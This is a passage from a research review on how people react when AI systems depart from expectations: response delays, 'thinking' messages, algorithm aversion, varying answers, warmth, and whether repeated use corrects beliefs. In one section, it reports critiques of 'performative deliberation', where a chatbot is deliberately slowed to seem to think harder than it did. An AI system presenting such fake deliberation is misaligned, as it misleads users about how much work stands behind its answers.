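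The phone-plan experiment of 2022 compared an instant reply with a pause of about 2 seconds, while the GPT-4o experiment of 2026 compared a pause of about 2 seconds with a long one, so both results can be true. The two studies also measured different things, and a pause can make a chatbot seem both less sociable and more thoughtful.

However, the range of delays does not explain why the results for virtual characters differed from those for the text assistant. The characters' delays of 1.5 to 6.5 seconds largely overlap with the 2 to 9 seconds over which the assistant's ratings rose.

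The medium may affect how users interpret a wait. In spoken conversation, people usually start to answer within a second, and a silence of more than about four seconds suggests that something has gone wrong. In a text chat, people are used to waiting while the other person types. A six-second wait therefore breaks a much stricter convention when a character stands silently in front of someone than when a cursor pulses.

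Lavnikevich (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, a master's thesis at RWTH Aachen University, tested the same design in voice and text. Participants heard or read pre-written answers after 0.4 or 6 seconds and decided whether to believe them, knowing that half were wrong. In the voice study (34 people), participants tended to believe answers more often after the short delay. The text study (36 people) showed no such general tendency. This fits the idea that people are less patient with silence in speech, but the evidence is only suggestive because the two studies had separate participants and the differences were small.

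The thesis also tested the effect of task difficulty. People may judge an algorithm more favourably after a delay if they think the task is hard for it, as Efendić and colleagues found with forecasts. Lavnikevich therefore expected people to believe answers to simple questions more after a short delay and answers to complex questions more after a long one. The text results were in the expected direction, but the interaction between delay and complexity was not statistically significant in either study.

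This is a weak test of the difficulty account. The samples were small, and "complex" questions were those that asked for an explanation instead of a fact. Participants may not have thought that explaining why metal feels cold was harder for a language model than naming a planet. Tan and colleagues likewise found that the effect of a delay did not depend on whether the task was creation or advice, but neither kind was clearly harder for the model. To test the account properly, researchers would need to ask people how difficult they think each task is for the AI.

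The two experiments also differed in whether participants could compare speeds, as did the studies of older algorithms. Each participant in the GPT-4o experiment saw only one response time, while those in virtual reality met both fast and slow characters within about half an hour. Neither experiment varied whether people could compare speeds, so this explanation remains untested.

### Messages that show the AI "thinking"

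Many chatbots now show text about what the model is doing while users wait. This text could encourage people to interpret the delay as deliberation, so Tan and colleagues showed only a cursor.

In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to describe a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. A chatbot replied to each with a suggestion. One group first saw a panel that showed, for five seconds, a short statement about the chatbot's aim to be supportive and understanding. A second group saw a statement about expert knowledge, and a third saw no panel. The chatbot generated its suggestions from the same instructions for all three groups.

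The supportive statement raised ratings of the chatbot's warmth to 4.71 out of 7, from 4.01 with no panel. The statement about expertise raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. Ratings of competence did not reliably differ. One participant felt that the chatbot had taken time to answer "mindfully", but the wait irritated another.

The panel came with a wait that the third group did not have, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the message from that of the delay. The two kinds of message can be compared more fairly, because both stayed on screen for five seconds. People who saw the supportive message rated the chatbot's emotional responsiveness at 49 out of 100, compared with 39 among those who saw the message about expertise. The content of the message therefore matters, whatever the wait contributes. To measure the wait's effect, researchers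 would have to show some people an empty panel for five seconds and others the message with no added delay.

Cox and colleagues chose GPT-4o over GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, because GPT-5 took too long to respond even with its reasoning set to the minimum. Researchers who want their experiments to run smoothly may therefore avoid the slow models whose delays most need studying.

### Should designers slow a chatbot down on purpose?

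If a pause makes answers seem more thoughtful, a company could add one. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools might slow responses even when the model could answer sooner. Their argument relies on "positive friction", the idea that a small obstacle can make people think instead of acting automatically. A tutoring program, for example, could use the pause to ask students what they expect the answer to include. *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, NYU Tandon's account of the research, similarly argues that since some delay is unavoidable, designers might as well use it.

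In *AI researchers want AI to fake "thinking"*, the technology writer Mike Elgan (2026) objects that adding delays would deceive people. Participants believed something false, he argues, since the length of the delay had nothing to do with the question or the answer, and designers who add delays would be exploiting that mistake instead of correcting it. Elgan would prefer answers to come as fast as possible, and suggests that random response times might teach people that a chatbot does not think as a person does.

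Tan, one of the researchers, told WSN that a designer who wanted a model to "appear more powerful than it actually is" could slow it down. The paper discusses "performative deliberation", in which a system imitates mental effort and leads people to credit it with more reasoning than it has done. Users can't easily protect themselves from this because they can't check how long a model needed. Tan and colleagues recommend telling users when a designer has set the pace to influence them, or letting them control it. They also warn that even a short artificial wait could be dangerous in health care and other urgent settings.

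The two justifications for a delay differ ethically. A pause that gives students time to form their own answer can work even if they know its purpose. A delay can also make an answer seem better because users think the model is deliberating, but that belief is false, and the effect would probably disappear if the chatbot told them it had finished 8 seconds earlier.

Evidence for the first kind of benefit is limited in this setting. In Park's experiments with an older algorithm, people were better at telling good advice from bad when it came slowly. But in the GPT-4o experiment, only five of the 140 people who noticed a delay described using the time, for example to reread the instructions. The researchers report how participants rated the assistant, but not whether those who waited longer produced better slogans or gave better advice.

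The danger of misplaced trust is also unproven, since ratings of trustworthiness did not rise with the delay. An unearned reputation for thoughtfulness could still affect which product people buy or how carefully they check an answer. *Worth the Wait* advises against adding delay to make answers seem more thoughtful on practical grounds, because longer waits on compar:IA did not detectably improve users' opinion of the answers and led users to ask fewer follow-up questions. It does support testing whether a stored answer should appear at a readable pace.

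They also propose an experiment to help determine whether the slower display deceives users. Everyone would see the same answer on the same schedule, but half would learn that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If the slower display lost its advantage among those people, the advantage would have come from a mistaken inference about effort. If the advantage remained, the slower text would probably just be easier to read, and a designer could use it without misleading anyone.

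## What happens when an AI's behaviour departs from expectations

People expect machines to be fast, accurate, predictable and unfeeling. A slow reply is a small departure from this stereotype. A machine can also make a mistake, answer the same question differently on different days, or seem to care about the person it is talking to. Researchers have mostly studied these other departures without varying response time.

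As with speed, a researcher has to know what people expected before attributing a change of opinion to surprise. Asking them beforehand may draw attention to the quality under study, so some researchers ask a separate group, which shows what people expect on average but not what each participant in the main experiment expected. Others ask afterwards, or infer the expectation from the reaction. Answers given afterwards can't show that surprise caused enjoyment, because someone who has just enjoyed talking to a chatbot may say that it did better than they expected, whatever they actually expected.

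### When a machine makes a mistake

Psychologists have long suspected that people expect automation to be almost perfect. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) traces this idea to Dzindolet and colleagues (2002). It also cites a 2021 study by Renier and colleagues, in which people quickly lost trust in algorithms after an error, regardless of how serious the error was. If people expect near perfection, almost any mistake will be an unwelcome surprise.

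In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term in the title and examined what happens when people see an algorithm make mistakes. In five studies with 2,367 people, participants chose whether to tie their bonus to a model's forecasts or a person's.

In Study 1, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done. Some first saw how accurate a model had been on 15 students, some saw how accurate their own forecasts were, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to rely on the model or themselves for ten more students, and earned a dollar for each forecast that came close enough.

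The model did better than the human forecasters in all five studies. When it ranked American states by number of airline passengers, its errors were about half as large as theirs. Yet people who had seen its results were less likely to bet on it. In three of the four studies that tested this, the same was true of people who had watched the model beat the human. Seeing a human's errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

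Confidence ratings showed a similar pattern. In Study 1, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. People's confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 if they had seen no results and 2.47 if they had seen their own results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People had more confidence in the model than in themselves until they saw it make mistakes. This helps to reconcile algorithm aversion with the finding in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They may prefer an algorithm whose errors they have not seen.

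### How much did people expect of the model?

Study 3b, with 1,036 people, measured expectations directly, which is rare. Participants who had seen no results expected the model to get the exact rank of 30.4 of the 50 states, but it got 6.0. Because Dietvorst and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, this estimate is a good guide to what the other groups would have expected before seeing any results.

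These participants also overestimated themselves, expecting to get 16.7 states exactly right when people actually got 2.2. Experience lowered both estimates by about half. Participants who saw the model's results expected 15.2 perfect forecasts from it, and those who saw their own expected 8.4 from themselves. On this measure, they learned about as much, in proportion, from their own mistakes as from the model's. Only the confidence ratings and the bets suggest that they judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own.

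An unrealistic hope of perfection therefore can't be the whole explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues also looked at participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among those who had not seen the model's results, 63% bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Beliefs about learning may be part of the explanation. Participants thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If a machine cannot learn, it will repeat its error, whereas a person's error may be a lapse. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites work by Berger and colleagues that also points to doubts about whether algorithms learn, and to inflated expectations. The belief that people learn better resembles the negative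 machine heuristic's view of machines as "rigid", but Dietvorst and colleagues did not measure the heuristic.

Study 3a illustrates the weakness of asking people afterwards whether an AI met their expectations. Participants rated the model's performance compared with what they had expected, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). Those who had seen only the model's results averaged 2.99, almost exactly "as expected". Participants who had seen no results averaged nearly the same, 3.12, so the ratings are probably weak evidence of whether the model surprised or disappointed people.

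### When the algorithm is the normal choice

Most experiments on algorithm aversion use tasks that a human would normally do. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) suggests that people may be averse to whichever option is unusual, and that until now this has usually been the algorithm.

Two experiments with 1,199 people in the United States tested the idea. In the first, participants read about a college where either human officers or an algorithm normally reviewed applications. They read that the normal method had been in place for ten years, that 85% of the field used it, and that the system depended on it. They then read about a test in which either an officer or the algorithm reviewed 100 old applications to find the 30 from students who had failed to graduate, and missed 16 of them. In the second experiment, a human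 analyst or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

Participants rated how serious the mistake was and how concerned they were about continued use of the method. Tariq and colleagues averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 6. Participants also chose whether a human or an algorithm should do the job in future.

| Task and normal method | Severity of algorithm's error | Severity of human's error | Still chose the algorithm after its error | Still chose the human after the human's error |
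|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, human normal | 5.01 | 4.23 | 11% | 55% |
| Admissions, algorithm normal | 4.91 | 4.60 | 19% | 18% |
| Loudspeakers, human normal | 5.36 | 4.68 | 6% | 48% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithm normal | 5.16 | 4.93 | 31% | 7% |

When the algorithm was the normal method, participants still judged its mistakes more harshly than the human's, but the gap shrank by more than half in both experiments. In the admissions experiment, it shrank mainly because participants became harsher on the human, whose severity score rose by 0.37 while the algorithm's fell by 0.10. Tariq writes in The Week's *As the status quo shifts we're becoming more forgiving* that people became more forgiving of algorithmic mistakes, which describes their choices better than their severity ratings.

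Participants' choices changed much more. With loudspeakers, they went from strongly favouring the human to favouring the algorithm. Even so, being the normal method protected humans more than algorithms. After the normal method made an error, about half of participants still chose it when it was a human, but only 19% and 31% did when it was an algorithm.

Preferring the normal method can be reasonable rather than biased, because a method that most of an industry has used for ten years probably works fairly well, and replacing it costs money. Tariq and colleagues acknowledge this, and it may explain why the description changed choices more than severity ratings, since rating a mistake as serious doesn't involve paying for a replacement.

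The experiments also do not establish which kind of expectation mattered. Tariq and colleagues told participants who or what normally did the job, but did not ask how many mistakes they expected. People might expect a long-established algorithm to be accurate, and then be more shocked when it missed over half of the cases. The severity ratings moved slightly in the opposite direction. The results therefore show that people judge an error partly by whether it was made by whoever or whatever usually does the job, but not that the error surprised them less. The scenarios were also imaginary, and Tariq and colleagues did not preregister either study.

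### Reports that an AI did better or worse than expected

People often hear how well an AI performs before they try it. Liu and Zhang studied such reports in December 2025 with 491 people recruited through a Chinese research platform, social media and local networks. Most had already used AI for health information. Participants read about an AI that answers health questions but never used it or saw any of its answers.

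Liu and Zhang randomly assigned each participant to one of eight combinations of media message, system description and report from earlier users. Participants first read the media message, which stressed either the convenience of such systems or their inaccurate answers and missed warning signs. They then read a description of either ChatAI, a general-purpose system, or DocAI, a system trained for medical consultation. Finally, they read the report from earlier users. In the positive version, those users had found the AI clearer, more cautious or more reliable than expected. In the negative version, the AI gave vague or inconsistent explanations, left out warnings or fell below expectations.

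On average, the positive report improved people's attitudes to the AI, raised their intention to use it and lowered the risk they saw in it. Liu and Zhang measured each effect by partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside the other factors. The report explained about 9% of the variation in attitudes, 5% in intentions and 7% in perceived risk. The DocAI label had smaller effects in the same directions. The media message about dangers greatly increased perceived risk, explaining about 20% of the variation, but did not change average attitudes or intentions.

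Because people's regard for an actor should affect how they take a surprise, Liu and Zhang expected a good report to help DocAI more than ChatAI. Adding up the coefficients they publish gives the effect of a positive rather than a negative report on intention to use the AI, on a seven-point scale:

| Media message | System | Increase in intention | Part associated with lower perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
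| Benefits | ChatAI | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Benefits | DocAI | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Risks | ChatAI | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Risks | DocAI | 1.24 | 0.07 |

The good report made a large difference only for DocAI, and only after people had read about the dangers. Perhaps a warning makes people look for reassurance, which a good report on a specialised system provides. But among people who had read about the dangers and then a bad report, intentions to use DocAI and ChatAI were practically the same, despite DocAI's apparent competence.

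This pattern needs replication. The interaction between all three factors explained less than 1% of the variation in intentions, and its p-value was 0.049, rising slightly above 0.05 in other versions of the analysis. The corresponding result for perceived risk was more stable. But perceived risk accounted for little of the increase in intention, as the last column shows. Participants answered the questions about risk and intention at the same time, so even that small part may not reflect cause and effect.

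A larger problem is that no participant read a report of the AI performing as expected. Liu and Zhang compared reports of surprisingly good and surprisingly bad performance, so participants may simply have preferred an AI with good reviews. To isolate the effect of surprise, the researchers would have needed a report of equally good performance that earlier users had expected.

Liu and Zhang measured participants' own expectations before the experiment, but used them only to adjust the results in a secondary analysis. They did not test whether the same report had more effect on people whose expectations it contradicted. The report also described other people's surprise, so someone who already thought highly of medical AI could have read that it was "more reliable than expected" without being surprised.

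### Different answers to the same question

Many people expect a machine to give the same answer to a question every time, as a calculator does. A language model's answers usually vary because it picks each word partly at random from the likely ones. Most chatbots show only one answer, so users rarely see this variation.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed people how GPT-4's answers to the same question vary. Nineteen people at a university, mostly computer science students, each considered one of four questions. They saw a single answer, ten answers side by side, and another ten with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. After each display they rated their workload, their trust in the system and how human it seemed.

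The displays had no statistically significant effect on any of these ratings, but with 19 participants, the study could have detected only a large effect. Some questions also produced little real disagreement. For example, GPT-4's answers always identified Jupiter as denser than Saturn, and only the explanations varied.

A logic puzzle about three women produced clearer contradictions. Asked which of them had an elder brother, GPT-4 sometimes correctly named Clarissa, the youngest in her family, and sometimes named Keira, the oldest in hers. One participant concluded that "it has no idea what it's talking about". Another called the answers very lifelike. Two participants with other questions also commented on varying answers. One took the variety as a sign of wide knowledge, and the other pointed out that a person asked the same thing ten times would also vary the answer.

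The comments suggest that the effect of inconsistency depends on how people interpret it, as expectancy violations theory would predict. They may see it as ignorance, breadth of knowledge or a human trait, and these reactions could cancel out when averaged. The type of question probably matters too, because conflicting answers to a puzzle can't all be right, but ten different suggestions about work and family life might all be useful.

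Swoopes and colleagues did not ask participants beforehand how consistent they expected the model to be. One participant said afterwards that the disagreement was surprising, but others may have known that a language model's answers vary, especially given what they studied. The interviews therefore can't show whether those who lost trust had expected consistency or would have distrusted contradictory answers from anyone.

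### A chatbot that pays attention

People also expect chatbots to be less personal than salespeople. Lew and Walther asked the 97 people in their separate survey how far they expected a salesperson or a chatbot to treat them as an individual and adapt its answers to them. The average was 5.76 out of 7 for the salesperson and 4.26 for the chatbot. This 1.5-point difference is about three times as large as the one for speed.

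If expectancy violations theory is right, an attentive chatbot should therefore earn more credibility than an equally attentive employee, because people expect less of the chatbot and are pleasantly surprised. The shoe-shop experiment tested this as well as the effect of speed. The customer had moved to Singapore and could not find shoes in size 10E. The more attentive representative said that it could not see the stock for Singapore and so did not know whether a 10E was available. The less attentive one said only that it could not see the stock for every region.

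Competence, trustworthiness and goodwill all received the highest ratings when the representative was both attentive and fast, whether it was an employee or a chatbot. Trustworthiness, for example, averaged 5.73 in that case and between 4.54 and 4.86 in the others. Lew and Walther concluded that a shared conversational script explained the results better than expectancy violations did. People seem to judge humans and chatbots by the same standard, expecting good service from either to be prompt and relevant.

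*When a Chatbot Disappoints You* (2024) reports a similar result for emotional support. To set expectations, the researchers labelled a chatbot as an expert or a non-expert, and the chatbot then gave either relevant or generic feedback. The feedback mattered more than the label. Relevant feedback improved people's opinion of the chatbot and made them feel that it acknowledged their emotions, whichever label it had.

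Some features of Lew and Walther's experiment may have hidden an effect of surprise. Viewers rated the attentive replies only about half a point more relevant than the others (4.96 against 4.42). The customer also left without buying anything, which may have lowered all the ratings. Lew and Walther suggest that people have too little at stake with a shop's representative for the theory to apply fully.

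Lew and Walther also excluded 115 of the 485 people they recruited, because those people could not correctly say afterwards whether the representative was a human or a chatbot. Metzger and colleagues found similarly poor memory for AI and human sources. Many ordinary users might therefore not hold a chatbot to any special expectation, because they have forgotten what it is. But the exclusions should have made any effect of the label easier to find, and the label still made no difference to credibility.

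Lew and Walther measured expectations in advance, which let them predict the direction of the result instead of explaining it afterwards. But they did not ask the viewers themselves, so they can't tell whether surprise had no effect or the viewers were not surprised.

### Warmth from a machine

Viewers found the chatbots less likeable than the supposed human employees, even when the chatbots paid attention to the customer. They rated how far the representative could be a friend or pleasant company, and the supposed employees averaged 4.06 against 3.30 for the chatbots. The relevance and speed of the replies did not reliably change this gap. Lew and Walther suggest that people judge a chatbot's usefulness by its behaviour, but that whether they see it as a potential friend also depends on knowing it is a chatbot.

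People who talk to chatbots about their own lives may react differently. Researchers reported in 2025 on interviews with 26 AI users from Chinese online communities, chosen partly because they tended to feel anxious about socialising. Most thought of chatbots as objective, unbiased and rational, and some told their chatbot to criticise them so that it would not favour them. Yet they were pleased when it was unexpectedly warm, and the researchers concluded that such surprises pleased them more than expected behaviour did.

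The interviewees combined machine-like expectations with human ones. They valued a listener that would not judge them, which fits the stereotype of an impartial machine, but they also enjoyed its sympathy. Some saw no need to keep reminding themselves during emotional conversations that they were talking to a program. This is close to the "toggling" that Sundar suggested.

These users described their expectations after they had got to know their chatbots. Someone who values a chatbot's warmth may remember expecting a colder machine because the contrast makes a better story. People who found the warmth false or unsettling are also less likely to have stayed in a community of AI users. The interviews show that users can welcome warmth from something they regard as a machine, but they don't show that users welcome it because it surprises them.

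Hong, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *I am not your typical chatbot*, had 204 people talk to a chatbot that improvised. Contrary to Burgoon's theory, people's enjoyment did not differ significantly between a chatbot that performed as expected and one that did unexpectedly well, which casts some doubt on the value of surprise. But a single session with an improvising chatbot is very different from months of personal conversation, and warmth may matter more to someone looking for support.

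## Whether repeated use corrects the stereotype

When a machine surprises someone, they may think differently of that machine without changing their view of machines in general. A customer whose parcel arrives two days after the date given by a shop's chatbot can decide that this chatbot is unreliable and still believe that machines are accurate. Repeated use corrects the stereotype only if enough of these surprises also change the person's view of machines in general.

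### Updating a belief, protecting it, or never testing it

Panitz, Endres and colleagues (2021), in *A Revised Framework for the Investigation of Expectation Update Versus Maintenance*, describe what people do when events contradict their expectations. Their model, ViolEx 2.0, combines research on subjects such as clinical fears, prejudice and movement control. They did not build it for AI, so extending it to AI still needs testing. The model separates generalised expectations, such as "machines are accurate", from expectations about a particular situation, such as "this chatbot will give me the right date".

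When the date turns out to be wrong, the customer can update the general belief. They may come to expect more mistakes from machines, or expect the same accuracy as before but feel less sure of it. Panitz and colleagues call this accommodation.

The customer can also explain the mistake away ("immunization" in the model). They might blame the courier for supplying bad data, or treat the chatbot as an exception, a cheap program unlike "real" AI. They might even reinterpret the belief so that the mistake no longer counts against it, for example by deciding that it applies to arithmetic but not to predicting deliveries.

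People who expect a situation to hurt tend to avoid it, so they never find out that it would have been painless. The negative machine heuristic could survive in the same way. A customer who thinks machines can't understand feelings will take a complaint about a ruined birthday present to a member of staff, and won't see how the chatbot would have handled it. People who hold the positive heuristic, that machines are accurate, use them and sooner or later encounter their errors. If this is right, use should correct too high an opinion of machines more easily than too low a one, unless people deliberately look for evidence, which Panitz and colleagues call experimentation. One example is asking a chatbot a question to which you already know the answer.

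The size of the surprise may matter too. People often dismiss small departures from their expectations as noise, and larger ones usually change those expectations more. But Panitz and colleagues suggest that people may treat a very large departure as an exception and learn little from it, though they note that researchers still need to establish when this happens. An absurd answer from a chatbot might therefore do less to change someone's idea of machines than a series of ordinary mistakes.

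### An overestimate that shrank

In experiments reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), people partly corrected one mistaken belief about machines. In the first experiment, 113 people watched another person and a robot decide which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each decision, they rated how confident the person or robot seemed, from 0 to 100. Colombatto and Fleming generated both sets of choices and response times from the same earlier participant's results, so the person and robot performed equally well. Even so, participants rated the robot's confidence at 54.2 on average and the person's at 45.7.

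The gap was largest at the start and narrowed as participants watched the robot and the person make 88 decisions each. It narrowed most among participants who had watched the person first. They seem to have expected the robot to be more confident than the person, then adjusted when it behaved much the same way. Three further experiments showed a similar pattern, including one in which an algorithm answered questions about countries' populations.

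Another experiment tested where the overestimate came from. Fifty-seven people first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both then performed the same task with 65% accuracy. Participants still rated the previously better one as more confident, by 58.9 to 55.1. So believing that something is accurate makes it seem more confident, even after its accuracy has changed. When the task was to name the emotion on a face, people did not rate the algorithm as more confident than a person overall, perhaps because they don't expect machines to be good at reading emotions. Both results fit the machine heuristic, although Colombatto and Fleming did not measure it.

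The correction was incomplete. At the end of the first experiment, participants still rated the robot as more competent than the person, with a standardised difference of 0.70, and as somewhat more trustworthy. Participants also had help that chatbot users rarely get. After every 11 decisions, they usually received a score showing how closely their ratings matched the other agent's actual confidence. These scores, rather than watching the robot, may have narrowed the gap.

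These experiments mainly concern confidence. Participants thought the person and the robot were each more confident when deciding quickly, and the effect was about a quarter stronger for the robot. Colombatto and Fleming did not ask how quickly participants expected either one to decide, so the result doesn't show whether watching the robot changed that expectation.

### Learning about half as much as the evidence allows

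In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how much people learned from each answer an AI gave. They told 240 American adults that one AI assistant would help with three tasks: finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. They had written the answers in advance so that the assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

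Participants did ten rounds of each task, in random order. In each round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, a formula for how far new evidence should change a belief. For a run of right and wrong answers, it takes this form:

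change in belief = (outcome − current belief) ÷ (weight of the starting belief + number of answers seen)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weight is the number of observed answers that the starting belief counts as. For example, a person might think the AI is right 70% of the time and believe this as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers, which is a weight of 9. If the next answer is wrong, their belief should change by (0 − 0.70) ÷ (9 + 1) = −0.07, to 63%. Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but on average only about half as much as they should have, so this person would end up at about 66%.

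The formula already allows for firm beliefs, so they don't explain the shortfall. Biswas and colleagues calculated each person's weight by asking what they would believe after one more right or wrong answer. But people may find such questions hard to answer, and random errors in their replies would make the learning look slower than it was. Many participants gave inconsistent or unusable replies, though the result was similar when the researchers applied looser rules about which replies to keep.

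Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. For each 10-point increase in their final estimate for one task, their first estimate for the next was about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. A bad experience with the AI on a grammar task could therefore lower someone's expectations of its travel plans.

Biswas and colleagues treat this carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict. Participants believed that one AI was doing all three tasks, and a system that is good at one thing may well be good at another. Someone who finds several mistakes in a new colleague's report would sensibly check the next one more carefully, even if it covers a different subject. The carry-over does show that people form a general impression of an AI, and experience would have to change that impression to correct a stereotype.

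People's first estimates differed widely. Each extra point on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation was associated with a first estimate about 8 points higher. People who scored higher on AI literacy also expected more of the assistant.

The experiment made it unusually easy to learn how accurate the AI was. Participants saw the right answer after every round, and they saw the AI's answer even when they had chosen not to use it. Outside the laboratory, people who expect an AI to be wrong are less likely to consult it, so they have fewer chances to find out that it is right.

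### Expecting to save a minute

Simple tasks provide the clearest evidence that a mistaken belief can persist despite repeated use. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks that took less than five minutes, including adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist and writing a short review of a water bottle. One group of 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take with and without help. Another 1,001 people did the tasks, either alone or with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, while a hidden timer ran.

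| Average time per task (seconds) | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| With AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 | 7.5 |

People predicted their own speed well but thought the AI would make them about twice as fast as it did. The actual saving was so small that it could have been due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, people with the chatbot took 10 seconds longer than people without it. Participants who imagined help from a highly intelligent person expected to save only about 11 seconds, far less than participants expected to save with AI. The expectation of a large saving therefore seems specific to AI. It resembles the stereotype that machines are efficient, though the researchers did not measure the machine heuristic.

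Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, found much the same with 1,237 people. Tasks took almost a minute longer with AI than people had predicted, while predictions for working alone were accurate. In one logic puzzle, people expected the AI to save more than two minutes, but using it took nearly two minutes longer, apparently because its explanations were long and hard to follow. The AI did save about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. The two papers come from the same team and use similar tasks, so the second repeats the first's result without independently confirming it.

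This mistake is not about response time. The time needed to finish a task with a chatbot has three parts:

total time = writing the prompt + waiting for the reply + reading and using the reply

In the study of 1,237 people, the model took an average of 2.89 seconds to reply. An instant reply would have saved hardly any time, because people spent most of the task writing prompts and dealing with the answers. Someone could predict the chatbot's response time exactly and still greatly overestimate how much time it would save them. A person who learns that AI doesn't save time on simple tasks may also still expect instant replies.

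The predictions and the actual times also came mostly from different people, so the results describe an average error rather than each person's error. People in the AI condition had to use the chatbot even for tasks they would normally do in their heads. But when other participants could choose, they used it for 38% of the easy tasks, so people sometimes turn to AI when it isn't likely to help.

### Why using the AI made the belief stronger

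If inexperience caused the overestimate, people should make better predictions after using AI. In the study of 1,237 people, those who used AI often were no more accurate than those who used it rarely. This is weak evidence against that explanation, since frequent users may have started with higher expectations.

In a more direct test within their larger project, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to do two tasks either with AI or alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. People who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started alone. Those who had started with AI also agreed less strongly that working alone was faster, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Starting with AI therefore moved people towards the mistaken belief that using it was faster, although both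 groups still thought, on average, that working alone was faster.

The participants had little chance to discover the mistake. They never saw the timer, and someone who has just used a chatbot to write a thank-you note doesn't know how long the note would have taken without it. They may also have mistaken ease for speed, since in the experiment that produced the times in the table, people with AI reported less mental effort than people without it. Ease can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the later experiment people who chose the AI reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone.

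Another possible explanation is that people kept using the same method out of habit, then justified the choice when the researchers asked which method was faster. Participants answered that question after choosing, so the experiment can't show whether the belief led to the choice or followed from it. The two tasks also take only a few minutes, and Yu and colleagues did not check whether the effect lasted.

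Differences in feedback could reconcile these results with the evidence for correction. Colombatto and Fleming scored people's estimates, and Biswas and colleagues showed the right answer every time. Yu and colleagues measured the time but kept it hidden. Similarly, Efendić and colleagues told people about each delay, and ratings of their slow algorithm fell as the predictions went on. Experience may correct a belief when it plainly shows people they were wrong, and may strengthen it when they have to judge by how it felt. But none of these researchers varied the feedback, and their experiments differed in many other ways. A simple test would show the timer to half the participants and have everyone do similar tasks with and without AI.

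### Days and weeks with the same machine

All these experiments lasted less than a day for each person, and beliefs may take longer to change. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who asked a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Each conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes. For one group, the model remembered earlier conversations; for another, it had information from a survey; and for a third, it had no information about the user. In all three groups, people came to see the model as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. Repeated use explained more of this change than personalisation did.

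Participants came to feel closer to the model, which suggests they were becoming less inclined to think of it as unfeeling. That would weaken the negative stereotype. The rise in perceived competence is harder to interpret because there is no agreed measure of the quality of advice about a strained friendship. Participants may have been correcting a low opinion or developing too high a one. Akbulut and colleagues also excluded people who missed a day, which may have removed those who liked the model least. They had no comparison group that used no AI, so they can't rule out that ratings rose because participants were answering the same questions again.

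An earlier five-week study, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), had such a comparison. In it, 89 people chatted with a popular AI model for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used the internet and AI as usual. But its reported results concern loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence, so they can't show whether anyone's idea of machines changed. Five days may also be too short. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) tracked users of a chatbot for four weeks because earlier research suggested that a shorter period would miss changes that don't follow a straight line.

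Changes over a few weeks can also come from novelty wearing off. In *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction*, Abendschein, Edwards and Edwards (2022) gave students a robot kitten to keep at home during the COVID-19 pandemic and interviewed nine of them after six weeks. The kitten purred, meowed and moved its paws when someone stroked its back, but it could not walk or learn. None of the nine had owned a robot before.

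Many students had expected more of the kitten, partly because they had seen advanced robots in the media. One student with three cats at home had "hyped it up" and was disappointed. Others had pictured hard white plastic and were pleased to find soft fur. The interviews suggest that people's first reactions depended on what they had imagined, as expectancy violations theory predicts. Several students played with the kitten often at first and less as the weeks passed. One said that it hadn't become boring but "just kind of blended into the rest of my life again".

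Getting used to the kitten did not necessarily change this student's mind about robots. People can lose interest in a machine and keep the stereotype, or go on enjoying it after their beliefs have changed. Some students also compared the kitten with more advanced machines, including a robot from a superhero film. Someone who thinks of the kitten as a toy and the film character as a proper robot can be disappointed by the kitten without expecting less of proper robots, because the kitten would be an exception in the terms of ViolEx 2.0.

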